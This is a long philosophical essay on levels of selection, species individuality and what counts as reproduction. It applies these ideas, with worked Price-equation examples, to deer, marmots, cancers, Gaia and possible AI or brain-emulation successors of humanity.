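The first term is the between-group part and the second is the within-group part. This version assumes that offspring have the same trait as their parents.

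Suppose there are two groups of ten, with eight cooperators in group A and two in group B. Each individual has 10 offspring plus 10 times its group's share of cooperators, except that cooperators have 2 fewer.

| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators at the start | 8 of 10 (80%) | 2 of 10 (20%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Offspring per cooperator | 16 | 10 | |
| Offspring per non-cooperator | 18 | 12 | |
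| Cooperators' offspring | 128 | 20 | 148 |
| All offspring | 164 | 116 | 280 |
| Cooperators afterwards | 78.0% | 17.2% | 52.9% |

Cooperators lose ground within both groups but gain ground overall, because the group with more of them grows faster.

Average fitness is 16.4 in group A, 11.6 in group B and 14 overall. Group A is 2.4 above the overall fitness and 0.3 above the overall share of cooperators, and group B is below both by the same amounts, so the covariance is 2.4 × 0.3 = 0.72. Dividing this by the overall fitness of 14 gives a between-group part of +0.051.

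Within each group, a cooperator has 2 fewer offspring than its neighbours. The variance of the trait is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 in both groups, so the covariance is −2 × 0.16 = −0.32, or −0.023 after dividing by 14. The two parts add up to +0.029, which is the rise from 50% to 52.9%.

The result depends on how unevenly the cooperators are spread between the groups. If the groups had started with six and four cooperators, the cooperators' overall share would have fallen to 47.1%. *Natural selection at multiple scales* (2024) measures this unevenness with a number, *r*, the fraction of the variation that lies between groups. It is 0.36 when the groups hold eight and two cooperators, and 0.04 when they hold six and four. In this example, cooperation spreads if 10*r* is greater than 2, the cost to a cooperator. This condition has the same form as Hamilton's rule, because *r* also measures how much more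 alike group members are than random members of the population. In simple models like this one, kin selection and group selection are two ways of describing the same calculation.

Biologists still argue about whether the two are equivalent in general. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jonathan Birch and Samir Okasha accept that the two are statistically equivalent, but think one can represent the causes of a particular case better than the other.

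The gain in the example also doesn't last if the groups never mix. If we repeat the calculation, the overall share of cooperators peaks at about 60% after five generations. By then group A makes up most of the population, so there is little variation left between groups, while the share of cooperators is still falling within each group. By the eleventh generation cooperators are below half of the population, and their share keeps falling. For them to persist, new groups that differ from each other have to form before cooperators disappear from the old ones. Crespi, in *Selection*, accordingly lists rapid turnover of groups among the conditions that favour group selection, along with large differences between groups, a small disadvantage to the individual and a large advantage to the group.

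### Why the arithmetic doesn't settle the cause

Okasha and Otsuka use Williams's example of fast deer to warn against treating the between-group part as the amount of group selection. A herd of fast deer does better than a herd of slow deer, but only because each fast deer does better. Williams called this kind of by-product a fortuitous group benefit. The between-group part is still positive, because herds with more fast deer have higher average fitness.

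The main alternative to Price's method is contextual analysis, a form of regression. It estimates how an individual's fitness depends on its own trait and, separately, on the average trait of its group:

*w* = *a* + *c*₁*z* + *c*₂*Z*

Here *a* is a constant, *c*₁ is the effect of the individual's own trait and *c*₂ is the effect of the group's average. If *c*₂ is zero, there is no group effect. The individual part of the change is *c*₁ times the variance of *z* across the whole population, and the group part is *c*₂ times the variance of *Z* across groups, both divided by *w̄*.

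Contextual analysis handles the fast deer correctly, since a deer's fitness doesn't depend on how fast its neighbours are. But it goes wrong when a group's total output is fixed. Suppose each herd has enough food for 100 fawns, whatever its members are like, and faster deer get more of it. A deer of a given speed then has fewer fawns in a faster herd, so contextual analysis gives a group effect, even though no herd produces more fawns than another. Biologists call this soft selection, and most who have considered the problem think it involves no group selection.

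The table applies both methods to the same two groups, one with eight carriers of the trait and one with two. In the second and third rows, being fast gives an animal 2 more offspring, but in the third row the rest of the herd has fewer as a result.

| Case | Price: between groups | Price: within groups | Contextual: group | Contextual: individual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators | +0.051 | −0.023 | +0.064 | −0.036 |
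| Fast deer | +0.016 | +0.029 | 0 | +0.045 |
| Fast deer, fixed food | 0 | +0.032 | −0.018 | +0.050 |

Both methods always give the same total. For the cooperators, both also give a positive group part and a negative individual part, but the sizes differ. The group part in Price's method includes some of the fitness lost through cooperating, because groups with more cooperators lose more fitness this way.

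Okasha compared these methods in *Multilevel Selection and the Partitioning of Covariance* (2004), and by 2006 he had concluded that neither separates the causes correctly in every case. He preferred contextual analysis overall, except for genes that cheat during the formation of eggs and sperm. In his example, the "groups" are pairs of gene variants. An AA animal produces 4 successful eggs or sperm, an AB animal 3 and a BB animal 2, but A gets into 2 of the 3 that the AB animal produces. Each copy of A then leaves 2 copies and each B leaves 1, whatever its partner is, so contextual analysis gives no group effect even though the pairs differ in fitness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Eugene Earnshaw replied in 2015 that contextual analysis can handle this case as well.

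*Identifying Causes of Social Evolution* (2021) traces the disagreement to different assumptions about what happens inside a group. Contextual analysis assumes that a trait helps or harms its bearer by the same amount whoever else is in the group. Price's method assumes that members compete for shares of what the group has, so that one member's gain is another's loss. Both fit the same fitness data equally well, so collecting more data of that kind can't decide between them. To choose, someone has to intervene and find out how the trait works. Okasha's warning seems best read as saying that the levels aren't arbitrary, but that we need to know the mechanism before we can divide the change among them.

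Populations respond quickly when experimenters impose selection on groups in the laboratory, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Evidence from the wild is harder to get. In *Multilevel selection on individual and group social behaviour in the wild*, Philson, Martin and Blumstein (2025) used 19 years of observations of yellow-bellied marmots in Colorado, covering 723 animals in 172 social groups. They built a social network for each group from records of friendly contacts such as grooming and play. They then used contextual analysis to estimate how survival and reproduction depended on an animal's own position in the network and on the network's overall structure.

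The researchers had predicted that individual marmots' behaviour would matter more than group structure. Where they found effects, group structure mattered at least as much. For example, adult females with fewer social partners reproduced more successfully, and adult females in groups that were harder to split up were more likely to survive hibernation. But nobody rearranged the groups experimentally, so something else about the more cohesive groups might explain why their members survived. This kind of selection also doesn't require groups to have "offspring", since the study measured only the fitness of individual marmots.

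### Can selection act on a whole species?

Splitting into new species is a species' equivalent of reproducing, and extinction is its equivalent of dying. Species selection occurs if a trait makes some species split more often or last longer, and their daughter species tend to inherit it. The difficulty is deciding which traits belong to the species and which belong only to its members.

The palaeontologist Elisabeth Vrba and other early supporters of species selection required an emergent character, meaning a trait that arises from how the organisms interact and isn't just the sum of their individual traits. Lloyd thought this too strict and required only emergent fitness, meaning that the trait affects the success of the species in a way that doesn't reduce to the success of its members. Gould held the stricter view until Lloyd changed his mind.

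Variability shows the difference between the two tests, because it can give a species a better chance of lasting without being an emergent character. A deer species whose members vary a lot may survive a new disease because some of them happen to be resistant. No single deer is variable in this sense, but the variability isn't emergent, because it only summarizes how the deer differ. Gould and Lloyd add a practical reason for the looser test, which is that a biologist needs to know a lot about a trait's history to show that it is emergent, and fossils seldom preserve enough.

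Geographic range is a better-known candidate, and palaeontologists can measure it from fossils. In 1987 David Jablonski studied molluscs from the Late Cretaceous, the epoch that ended in a mass extinction 66 million years ago. He found that species with wide ranges lasted longer. Long-lived species might simply have had more time to spread, so he looked at species that arose shortly before the mass extinction. They already had the usual mix of wide and narrow ranges, which suggests that range affects survival and not the reverse. He also found that closely related species had similar ranges, as they should if daughter species inherit the trait. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites his work on fossil snails as an application of the emergent-fitness approach.

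The biologist Ernst Mayr rejected species selection altogether. He held that a species goes extinct because selection works against its members, so the real competition is between organisms. Lloyd replies that this confuses the deaths of the members with the extinction of the species. Every member of every species dies, but that doesn't explain why some species leave daughter species and others don't.

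I think there is a better version of Mayr's objection.

 

Some species may outlast others only because their organisms survive better, just as one herd of deer may outlast another because its members run faster. Some snails, for instance, have larvae that drift and feed in open water, which tends to spread the species over a wide area. If drifting larvae also help individual snails survive, wide-ranging species might last longer for that reason and not because of their range. Jablonski and Gene Hunt tested this in 2006 and found that range still predicted how long snail species lasted after they allowed for larval type. This supports species selection on range in these snails, though some other trait of the snails could still explain both how widely a species ranges and how long it lasts.

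Species selection is also very slow. If a deer species lasts a million years and a deer generation takes four, selection acts on the deer for 250,000 generations before the species dies out. Crespi concludes that selection among species can't be expected to build adaptations, although it can spread traits that make species split more often or last longer. Gould and Lloyd agree that species rarely evolve adaptations of their own, but they don't think this makes species selection weak, because a species can benefit from traits that selection built in its organisms. *Natural selection at multiple scales* also points out that the simple model above fails for lineages because it assumes that competition within and between groups happens on the same timescale.

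### Doing the sum for AI models, firms and states

The Price equation works on anything that comes in nested groups, whether or not the groups evolve. *Spatial Selection and the Multiscale Dynamics of Urban Change* (2025) uses it to split changes in average income across five levels, from small blocks of housing up to the Illinois side of a metropolitan area. Neighbourhoods don't have offspring the way deer do, so being able to apply the equation to them doesn't make them units of selection.

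*From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) extends the equation to firms that use both people and AI agents. It keeps the between-firm part and divides the within-firm part into selection among people, selection among AI agents, and cross terms that relate the fitness of one kind to the performance of the other. These terms add up exactly to the within-firm part if each member of the firm is a human-AI pair whose fitness and performance are the sums of the partners'. If people and AI agents are separate members, the sum needs a term for the difference between the average person and the average AI agent instead of the cross terms.

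To use the equation on real cases, we would have to measure at least the following.

| | Copies of AI models | Firms | States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members and groups | Running copies, in teams | People and AI agents, in firms | Local governments, in states |
| Trait | How often a copy shares computing time | A working practice | A tax rule |
| Fitness over a set period | Number of later copies that derive from it | Growth, or number of spin-off firms | Growth, or number of new states that split from it |
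| Inheritance | Whether later copies keep the trait | Whether new staff or spin-offs keep the practice | Whether new governments keep the rule |

How successful a firm or state appears depends on whether we measure its growth or its offspring. A firm that grows tenfold but leaves no daughter firms succeeds only by the first measure. Biologists make the same distinction for groups of animals, where a group's fitness can mean either the average number of offspring its members have or the number of new groups it produces. Only the second measure treats the groups as reproducing. States would be hard to study by that measure because there are only about 200 of them and they seldom split.

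We would also need to put back a term that the simplified equation leaves out, transmission bias, which covers differences between parents and offspring. It may be small for a gene in deer, but a developer could retrain every copy of a model to share computing time, and a firm could change a working practice in an afternoon. The average trait would then change a great deal without any selection. Okasha and Otsuka show that the effects of selection and transmission don't add up to the total change if the two are related, as they would be if the fastest-growing firms changed their practices the most.

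If all the copies of an AI model in a team are identical, the within-team part of the sum is zero, because there is no variation for selection to act on. Software makes it easier to find out how a trait works, because an experimenter could put the same copy into teams with different members and count how many later copies derive from it. Nobody can do this with a firm or a state. The result would still depend on who decides what to copy. If people choose, the fitness figures partly measure people's preferences.

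### What the three views say about the four successors

A brain emulation might do much of what an organism does without having an organism's life cycle. It could remember, make decisions and respond to its surroundings as a whole, as the original person did. But it would start as an adult rather than a fertilised egg, it wouldn't need a mate, and it needn't age. If someone deletes an emulation and restores it from a backup the next day, it is unclear whether one individual has died and another has begun. An emulation also has no dividing cells, so it wouldn't need to suppress competition among them.

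Selection could still act on emulations. By Gould and Lloyd's criteria, they could be individuals of a new kind if they had reasonably clear beginnings and ends, made copies that resembled them, and competed for hardware. Someone who thinks selection acts on organisms could then say that the same kind of process continues, acting on emulations as it did on the deer. But someone who counts growth, reproduction and death as part of being an organism would say that only some of the organism's functions continue.

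Groups of emulations could cooperate more readily than groups of people. If every team consists of copies of one person, nearly all the variation lies between teams and *r* is close to 1. In the example with the cooperators, cooperation would then spread even if it reduced each cooperator's offspring by almost 10. The same is true of teams of identical AI systems trained on human writing. Those systems might also take over the work of existing firms, one job at a time, until no people were left in them. If the firms still competed, someone who thinks selection acts on groups could say that the same groups had continued with different members, as a herd does when new deer replace those that die.

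With the human-AI pairs, selection on human organisms clearly continues. Whether the pair is also an interactor depends on whether its success comes from how the partners work together or just from having a capable person and a capable AI. Exchanging AI partners between families would help to show which, as long as the partners could still manage the change. (If neither could live without the other, the pair might be on its way to becoming a new individual.)

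Machines without human data could undergo selection individually or in groups if their designs varied and they built more machines like themselves. Species selection is harder to apply to them because Gould and Lloyd's account of what holds a species together depends on sex, and they leave asexual species aside. Crespi allows for selection among asexual lineages that multiply at different rates, and types of machine could also qualify if they split into new types and died out. If no humans remained, our species would be extinct, whether these machines, emulations or AI systems trained on human writing had taken over. In species selection, that would be one extinction among many, and the process would continue among the remaining species.

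## If lineages or species are the units, can something built be a descendant?

On Hull's account, only a lineage can survive a large transformation. He called lineages "evolvers" because they are what changes when selection acts on interactors. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody has directly claimed that evolvers are units of selection, but they are an obvious candidate for what lasts. For example, the lineage that runs from ancient fish to humans still exists, although those fish are gone.

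If the human line could continue in machines, the end of our species might be more like the end of those fish than the end of the dodo. That depends on whether something people build can be their descendant.

### A species as one historical thing

Any atom with 79 protons is gold, wherever it formed. If all the gold in the universe disappeared, new gold could still form. Philosophers traditionally thought of species in much the same way, as kinds that an animal belongs to because of its traits.

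The biologist Michael Ghiselin (1974), in *A Radical Solution to the Species Problem*, proposed that a species is an individual, by which he meant a particular thing, such as a firm, and not an organism. He compared the place of species in evolutionary theory to that of firms in economics. On this view, the name of a species is a proper name, and an animal doesn't need any particular properties to belong to the species. Organisms are parts of their species rather than examples of it. Okasha, in *Darwinian Metaphysics*, gives the example of Bill Clinton, who would be a part of *Homo sapiens*.

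Hull (1978), in *A Matter of Individuality*, argued that species must be historical entities, located in space and time, to play their role in evolution, because a kind defined by its properties can't change. If stripes are part of what makes something a tiger, a population that loses its stripes over a thousand generations has stopped being tigers rather than evolved into a different sort of tiger. For a species to evolve, it has to remain the same species while its properties change, so something other than those properties must hold it together. Ghiselin and Hull thought that descent does this.

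If life on another planet produced animals identical to tigers down to the last molecule, they wouldn't be tigers, because they would share no ancestors with ours. A cub born to tigers on Earth would be a tiger even if it had no stripes. Likewise, if all humans died next year, they could never arise again, as TalkOrigins' *Evolution and Philosophy* puts it, however closely some later species resembled them.

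Ghiselin later wrote that most philosophers held this view, though some disputed it. Mayr thought that some larger groups, such as families and orders, were grades that evolution could reach more than once. Devitt (2018), in *Historical Biological Essentialism*, argues that descent alone doesn't determine what a species is. He thinks the relevant history is how organisms with certain intrinsic properties evolved into organisms with others. To explain why polar bears are white, for instance, we need to know what they and their grizzly ancestors were like, not only that they descended from grizzlies.

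In *A (Not-so-radical) Solution to the Species Problem*, Wilson gives a looser version of the historical view, in which a species is a group of lineages and each lineage is a sequence of reproducing entities. Software would fit this definition, because a sequence of copies can form a lineage without mating. But the definition still requires reproduction, so a machine belongs to the human line only if someone or something human reproduced to make it.

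### Dying out and turning into something else

A species can disappear in two ways. Wolves or disease may kill the last deer, and then the line ends. Or the deer may change so much over a million years that palaeontologists give the later ones a new name. They call this pseudoextinction, because the population never dies out. Something similar happened to the dinosaurs as a group. *Tyrannosaurus* left no descendants, but birds are descended from small feathered dinosaurs.

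Convention partly determines when the old species ends, since no generation of deer would look very different from its parents. A strict follower of Ghiselin and Hull could even deny that a new species has arisen. A population that changes without splitting might be the same individual throughout, just as an adult is the same person as the child she was.

If the population does split, one branch can outlive the other. Suppose some deer reach an island, become a separate species and survive after the mainland deer die out. The mainland species is then truly extinct, but a daughter species survives. This is different again from unrelated animals filling the niche the deer left, as mammals did after most of the dinosaurs died.

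People who discuss the end of humanity often don't say which of these they have in mind. If everyone's descendants gradually became human-AI pairs, that could be a pseudoextinction. If brain emulations branched off while ordinary humans were still alive, and the humans later died out, our species would be extinct but might have a daughter species. If machines aren't our offspring at all, they would be in the position of the mammals.

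### What makes something a parent?

Godfrey-Smith (2009), in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, starts from something close to the everyday idea of reproduction, in which particular individuals cause a new individual of broadly the same kind to exist. He contrasts this with growth, with things that appear without definite parents, and with the production of waste and artefacts. By this contrast, a person who builds a robot would seem to have made an artefact rather than a child.

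However, Godfrey-Smith shows that living things raise problems for every part of this definition. "A new individual" is hard to apply to strawberries, which send out runners that take root and become separate plants. Some biologists count this as growth rather than reproduction because the plants are genetically identical. The ecologist Daniel Janzen applied the same reasoning to dandelions that produce seeds without sex, describing all the plants that come from one fertilised seed as parts of a single very large tree with no trunk. But if reproduction requires something genetically new, human identical twins would be two parts of one person, and a bacterium that divides without mutating hasn't reproduced, even though bacteria clearly evolve.

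Requiring offspring to be "the same kind" as their parents is a problem because the two can look very different. A fern, for example, releases spores that grow into small, flat, heart-shaped plants, and these produce ferns like the first. So looking nothing like people doesn't rule machines out as offspring. But the fern's cycle eventually returns to ferns, whereas machines need never produce another person.

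The hardest part is deciding what a parent has to contribute. James Griesemer, a philosopher of biology, defines reproduction as "multiplication with material overlap of propagules with developmental capacity". A propagule is whatever the parent releases to start a new individual, such as a seed or a fertilised egg. Under this definition, some of the offspring's material must have been part of the parent, and the offspring must develop the ability to reproduce rather than have it from the beginning. Griesemer thinks these conditions belong together because it is hard to see how a parent could pass such a complex ability to unorganised matter.

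Retroviruses, which include HIV, seem to be a counterexample. They carry their genes as RNA and reproduce roughly as follows:

1. A virus particle enters a cell, and its RNA serves as a template for a DNA copy.
2. The DNA copy becomes part of the cell's own DNA.
3. The cell uses that DNA to make new viral RNA and the proteins for new particles.
4. The RNA and proteins assemble into new viruses.

No part of a new retrovirus was ever part of its parent, unless the host cell happens to recycle some of the old particle. Godfrey-Smith calls this formal reproduction, because the parent determines the offspring's form but doesn't supply its matter. He concludes that natural selection doesn't require parents to contribute material, since retroviruses pass on small differences and evolve. He only requires that we know "who came from who, and roughly where one begins and another ends".

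Griesemer (2013), in *Scaffolded Development*, replied that HIV does meet his conditions. The infected cell scaffolds the virus's development, and he thinks the material relations between parent and offspring are too complex for a simple contrast between matter and form. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he finds material overlap in the pairing of strands during copying. This seems to save the definition by weakening it. If temporary pairing is enough, offspring no longer have to contain any material from their parents, and that requirement was the distinctive part of the original claim.

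### Does reproduction need replicators?

Godfrey-Smith also rejects the idea that natural selection needs replicators, meaning things that pass on their structure almost intact. Parents and offspring only have to be more alike than individuals picked at random. Suppose the deer in a herd have an average top speed of 50 km/h, those that breed average 54, and fawns inherit on average a quarter of their parents' advantage. The fawns will grow up to average 51 km/h. If the breeding deer have the same advantage in every generation, the herd gains about 1 km/h each time, even though fawns don't closely match their parents' speed.

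In deer, the accurate copying of genes underlies reproduction, as a defender of replicators will point out. But Godfrey-Smith imagines organisms whose DNA starts their development, then dissolves, and forms again only when they make eggs and sperm. Offspring could still resemble their parents, and selection could still change the population, without an unbroken series of DNA molecules.

Nanay (2009), in *Replication without replicators*, accepts cases like these but keeps replication by redefining it. He says that properties are copied, rather than things. A property of one object is a replica of a property of another if the two properties are similar and the earlier one helped produce the later one in a way that explains the similarity. "Similar" means more alike than the same property would be in two random members of the population.

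In Nanay's example, the colour in a colour photograph of an apple replicates the apple's colour, but the photograph isn't a copy of the apple. A son's blue eyes don't replicate his father's, because the colour of the father's eyes didn't cause the colour of the son's. Wealth, however, can replicate. If rich people survive more often because they can afford a vaccine, and they leave their money to their children, there is selection for being rich. The parents' wealth explains their children's, without any gene for wealth.

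By this standard, retroviruses replicate, and so do bacteria that pass genes to neighbours that aren't their offspring, even though this process has no parent in the usual sense. Nanay counts this as an advantage over accounts that depend on parents. But it also means he is answering a different question from the other two. Copying a property may be enough for the inheritance that selection needs, but it doesn't make one thing the child of another, since the photograph isn't a child of the apple.

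### Are AI models copied in the way viruses are?

Godfrey-Smith divides reproducers into three types:

- Simple reproducers can reproduce by themselves and have no parts that can. *Scaffolded Reproducers, Scaffolded Agents* gives a bacterium as the standard example.
- Collective reproducers have parts that can reproduce largely by themselves. A deer is one because its cells divide. A herd of buffalo that grows and splits in two is a more doubtful case, since perhaps only the buffalo are reproducing.
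- Scaffolded reproducers depend on reproductive machinery outside themselves. Viruses and genes are examples.

An AI model consists mainly of its weights, a very long list of numbers that determine how it responds to input. Like an isolated gene, the weights can't copy themselves. Other machinery copies both, and the copies can be copied in turn. If viruses are scaffolded reproducers, it seems a model could be one too.

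A virus makes the cell copy it, whereas people decide when to copy an AI model, just as growers decide which fruit trees to copy. All Red Delicious apple trees come from cuttings that trace back to one tree in Iowa, and growers have propagated the Pinot meunier grape from cuttings for hundreds of years. If growers take more cuttings from one that does well, its traits affect how many copies it leaves. The same could be true of a popular AI model, even though people decide when to copy it.

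It is harder to say where one model begins and another ends. A company that runs the same weights on a thousand computers might have one model or a thousand. This is the strawberry problem again. Godfrey-Smith's sensible answer is that if strawberry plants vary, differ in how many runners they produce and pass on those differences, they can evolve, whatever we call the process. Copies of a model could evolve in the same way if people modified some of them and then copied the modified versions.

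In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey (2026) describes today's language models as systems that persist and accumulate changes through retraining but don't reproduce independently. That fits a model whose developers overwrite it with each update. But if they keep the old version and train a new one from a copy, there are two models, and we can tell which came from which. By Godfrey-Smith's test this looks like reproduction, although it is far from a population that evolves without human help.

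Different parts of a model can also have different ancestors. Pinot Meunier grapevines have a mutation in the outer layer of cells at their growing tips, and each cutting preserves the separate layers. An outer cell in a French vine is therefore more closely related to an outer cell in a New Zealand vine than to the inner cells beside it. Developers can similarly combine components from different AI systems. The resulting model has no single family tree, although each component has a clear one.

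All this concerns how one AI model could descend from another. It doesn't make the first one a descendant of people.

### What in training could count as parentage?

Developers usually start with random weights and adjust them repeatedly so that the model gets better at predicting text people wrote. They may train it further on other tasks. At least three features of this process could connect a new model to something earlier.

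**Copied weights.** Developers often train a copy of an existing model's weights instead of starting from scratch. This is the best case for parentage between models, because there is usually one definite source, most of the structure comes from it, and small differences can pass to the next version. On Nanay's account, the weights are properties that the process copies. Griesemer's original definition excludes this case if the copy is on new hardware. His reply about HIV doesn't obviously help, because RNA and DNA strands physically join during copying, and the files on two disks do not.

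In **distillation**, developers train a new model to imitate an earlier model's answers. The new model acquires a way of behaving, but it need not receive any of the earlier model's weights and can even have a different internal design. For Nanay, this counts as replication as long as the earlier model's behaviour explains the resemblance. For Godfrey-Smith, the nearest biological case may be a prion, a misfolded protein that causes other proteins of the same type to misfold. The prion transmits one feature to something that already exists, and he finds it very doubtful that this is reproduction. Distillation transmits far more than one feature, so it is a stronger candidate for reproduction, especially if the new model started with random weights. But the more a developer uses it to adjust an already capable model, the more it resembles teaching rather than reproduction.

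A model trained on human writing picks up grammar, facts, arguments and turns of phrase. On Nanay's account, many properties of the writing replicate, but it is much less clear that the writers are the model's parents.

Suppose a model learns from ten trillion words, a million of which came from one writer. Her share is one in ten million. A share that small is compatible with ancestry, since a doe's expected share of a descendant's genome falls to about the same level after 23 generations, and she is still its ancestor. But a definite series of parents and offspring connects the doe to her descendant, while the writer contributes to the model directly, along with millions of others. If she had written nothing, the model would be almost exactly the same. Godfrey-Smith's everyday definition requires that particular individuals be mainly responsible for the new one, and any single writer's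 contribution falls far short of that.

We could instead call the whole population of writers the parent. The model would then have a single parent, but a strange one, because that population has never produced another population of writers in this way, and the model isn't one. It seems more accurate to say that human culture has passed into the model than that humans have given birth to it. If culture itself forms lineages, this is still a kind of descent, but in the line of texts and ideas rather than of people.

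Designing the hardware or the training method is a weaker connection than any of these. Engineers cause the model to exist, but that doesn't make it their descendant, just as a dam isn't the offspring of the beavers that built it.

### The four successors as descendants

The table applies each account to the link between humans and the successor. It does not cover whether later members of the successor population descend from earlier ones.

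| Successor | Parent and offspring must share material | It must be clear who came from whom | Copying a property is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain emulations | No | Arguably yes, one person for each emulation | Yes, for memories, habits and whatever else the scan captures |
| AI systems trained on human writing | No | No, or only from a vast crowd | Yes, for features of the writing |
| Human and AI pairs | Yes for the human partner, no for a copied AI | Yes for each partner | Yes for both partners |
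| Machines with no human data | No | No, they are artefacts | No, or hardly anything |

The accounts differ most on emulations. An emulation has one definite source, closely resembles it, and depends on outside machinery to produce it, so it is rather like a retrovirus. The main doubt is whether it is a new individual. If the scan leaves the person alive, there are two individuals, and this could be reproduction. If the scan destroys the brain and produces one emulation, someone who thinks a person is a pattern will say that the same individual has changed form. Godfrey-Smith notes that reproduction can shade into transformation as well as into growth. Either way, Ghiselin defined a species partly by reproductive competition among its parts, so emulations that competed only with each other for copying probably wouldn't belong to our species and would at most be a daughter species.

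Only the human-AI pairs clearly belong to the human line on all three accounts, and they belong to it because of their human half. If the pairs kept having children with people who had no AI partner, there would be no reason to call them a new species. The AI half has its own line of copies. If it became so important that the human half eventually dwindled to nothing, the human line would end then, even though the line of pairs had seemed continuous.

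Machines without human data are not descendants of humans, but they could still be parents of other machines. A machine that built another and gave it some of its own parts would satisfy Griesemer's condition about material better than an emulation does. The new machine would then have to develop the capacity to build others. These machines could start a lineage, though the makers of its first member would not be its ancestors.

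### A dog that became a parasite

Even if one of these successors passed every test, it might not be what people mean when they hope humanity will continue, as a disease of dogs shows.

Canine transmissible venereal tumour is a cancer that spreads between dogs, mainly when they mate. The cancer cells themselves, rather than a virus, pass to the new dog and go on dividing there. All of these tumours descend from the cells of one dog. Adrian Baez-Ortega and colleagues compared 546 of them and estimated in 2019 that the cancer arose between 4,000 and 8,500 years ago. A 2014 estimate was about 11,000 years. Rainey counts such cancers, which also occur in Tasmanian devils and shellfish, as Darwinian populations in their own right.

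The tumour passes every test of descent. Each cell contains material from the cell that divided to produce it, the line of descent is clear, and the copying preserves most of a dog's genome. By Janzen's reasoning about dandelions, the original dog may still be alive, as a very old animal scattered across the world. But if every other dog died and laboratories kept the tumour cells growing in dishes, hardly anyone would say that dogs had survived.

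A follower of Ghiselin and Hull can explain why the tumour isn't a dog. Its cells don't breed with dogs, so it split off from the species long ago. But every daughter species has split off from its parent, and people don't usually think this stops it from carrying on the line. Requiring descent to pass through eggs and sperm doesn't help much, because it would exclude strawberry runners and brain emulations as well as the tumour.

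The tumour has lost nearly all the traits of a dog, including a body, senses and behaviour. Devitt's view handles this better, since it defines a species partly by the intrinsic properties of its organisms. But humans have also lost many of the traits of their fish ancestors, and calling us their descendants is uncontroversial. Perhaps the difference is that every generation between fish and humans consisted of functioning animals that lived much as their parents had, while the tumour stopped being an animal almost at once. A rule based on this difference would need to specify how much an offspring can lose in one step, and neither Ghiselin's account nor Hull's contains such a rule.

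There is already a human version of this. For more than seventy years, laboratories have grown cells from the tumour that killed Henrietta Lacks in 1951. If those were the last human cells on Earth, they would still descend from humans in an unbroken line, with shared material at every division. An emulation of a single person would fail Griesemer's test, but most people would probably see more of humanity in it than in the cells.

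## Can something that never reproduces be selected?

Every account so far requires entities to leave copies or offspring, but some of the things people hope will last do neither. There is only one biosphere, and it has no offspring. The same may be true of civilisation, if it forms a single organised whole, and of an AI system that keeps running. Since the early 2000s, several biologists and philosophers have argued that selection can still act on such things because some last longer than others, which is called persistence-based selection. If this is the same kind of process that made deer run fast, a digital successor could continue it without having descendants.

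### One Earth and no offspring

The dispute grew out of the Gaia hypothesis. James Lovelock proposed that life and its surroundings form a system that keeps the Earth fit for life, much as a deer's body regulates its temperature. Biologists explain the deer's temperature control by selection among deer. Richard Dawkins and Stephen Jay Gould objected that no such explanation could work for Gaia. In *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, Arthur (2026) summarises their objection that there is only one Gaia, so there is no population, and that it produces no daughter planets, so there is no reproduction. Lewontin's conditions can't be met, because they require differences between individuals and there is only one individual.

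Dawkins also distinguished growth from reproduction. Complex bodies evolved over many generations, each of which developed afresh and sometimes turned out slightly better than the last, whereas the biosphere has grown without reproducing.

The objection can be avoided without proposing a new kind of selection. Meynell and Lopez (2025), in *Gaia*, argue that the Earth could be an organism without being the sort of individual that evolves by natural selection, in which case the critics' objection would not rule it out. Gaia may also need no explanation. Boyle, Moody and colleagues (2025), in *Persistence selection between simulated biogeochemical cycle variants for their distinct effects*, acknowledge a respectable case that life has destabilised its environment at least as often as it has stabilised it. But the objection applies to anything that is the only one of its kind and doesn't reproduce,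 so it matters here even if Lovelock was wrong about the Earth.

### Counting survivors instead of offspring

The philosopher Frédéric Bouchard proposed measuring fitness by how long a lineage persists rather than by how many offspring it leaves. One of his cases is the quaking aspen, which spreads by sending up new trunks from its roots. An aspen grove in Utah called Pando covers about 40 hectares and has lived for thousands of years, possibly tens of thousands. As in the strawberry problem, we could count a new trunk as an offspring or as a new part of the same tree. Bouchard's measure doesn't require us to choose, because the grove lasts equally long either way.

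In 2014 the biochemist W. Ford Doolittle, who had been one of the harshest critics of the Gaia hypothesis, argued that natural selection can work through survival alone, among things that neither reproduce nor compete.

Suppose we start with 1,000 fragile systems and 1,000 durable ones. If 10% of the fragile systems and 1% of the durable ones collapse every century, then 1,000 × 0.9^*t* fragile systems and 1,000 × 0.99^*t* durable ones remain after *t* centuries.

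| Centuries | Fragile systems left | Durable systems left | Durable share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 10 | 349 | 904 | 72% |
| 50 | 5 | 605 | 99% |

The average risk of collapse falls from 5.5% a century to about 1.1%, but no system has changed. The durable kind makes up a larger share of the systems that remain, even though its numbers fell by almost 400. Someone who saw only the survivors might think that something had improved them.

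Okasha thought this sort of selection real but uninteresting, since it applies equally to atoms that decay and buildings that people demolish. Godfrey-Smith, quoted in *Function, chance and purpose in the biosphere*, called it "a pale analogue of the Darwinian process". Their criticism is fair for this example. *Overlapping attempts to falsify and Darwinize the Gaia hypothesis* also points out that sorting can only use up the variety that was there at the start, whereas deer can evolve to run faster than any of their ancestors. Arthur compares sorting to pouring gravel through a series of finer and finer meshes. The last mesh alone would have left the same stones at the bottom, even though they look like the product of a long process of refinement.

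The example also doesn't help with a single system. If there is only one, its share is 100% until it collapses.

### How a survivor could improve

Doolittle answers the first problem by arguing that real systems change while they survive, so a system that lasts longer has more time to pick up further traits that help it last.

Suppose we add to the example that any system that gets through a century then has a 2% chance of gaining a trait that halves its risk of collapse. A durable system has a 66% chance of gaining at least one such trait before it collapses, while a fragile system has only a 15% chance. But a fragile system that gains one has a 28% chance of gaining a second, because it is now likely to last longer, and one that gains a second has a 44% chance of gaining a third. About 18 of the 1,000 fragile systems would gain all three. This version does produce something new, because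 those systems would then have a 1.25% risk of collapse per century, a level that no fragile system had at the start.

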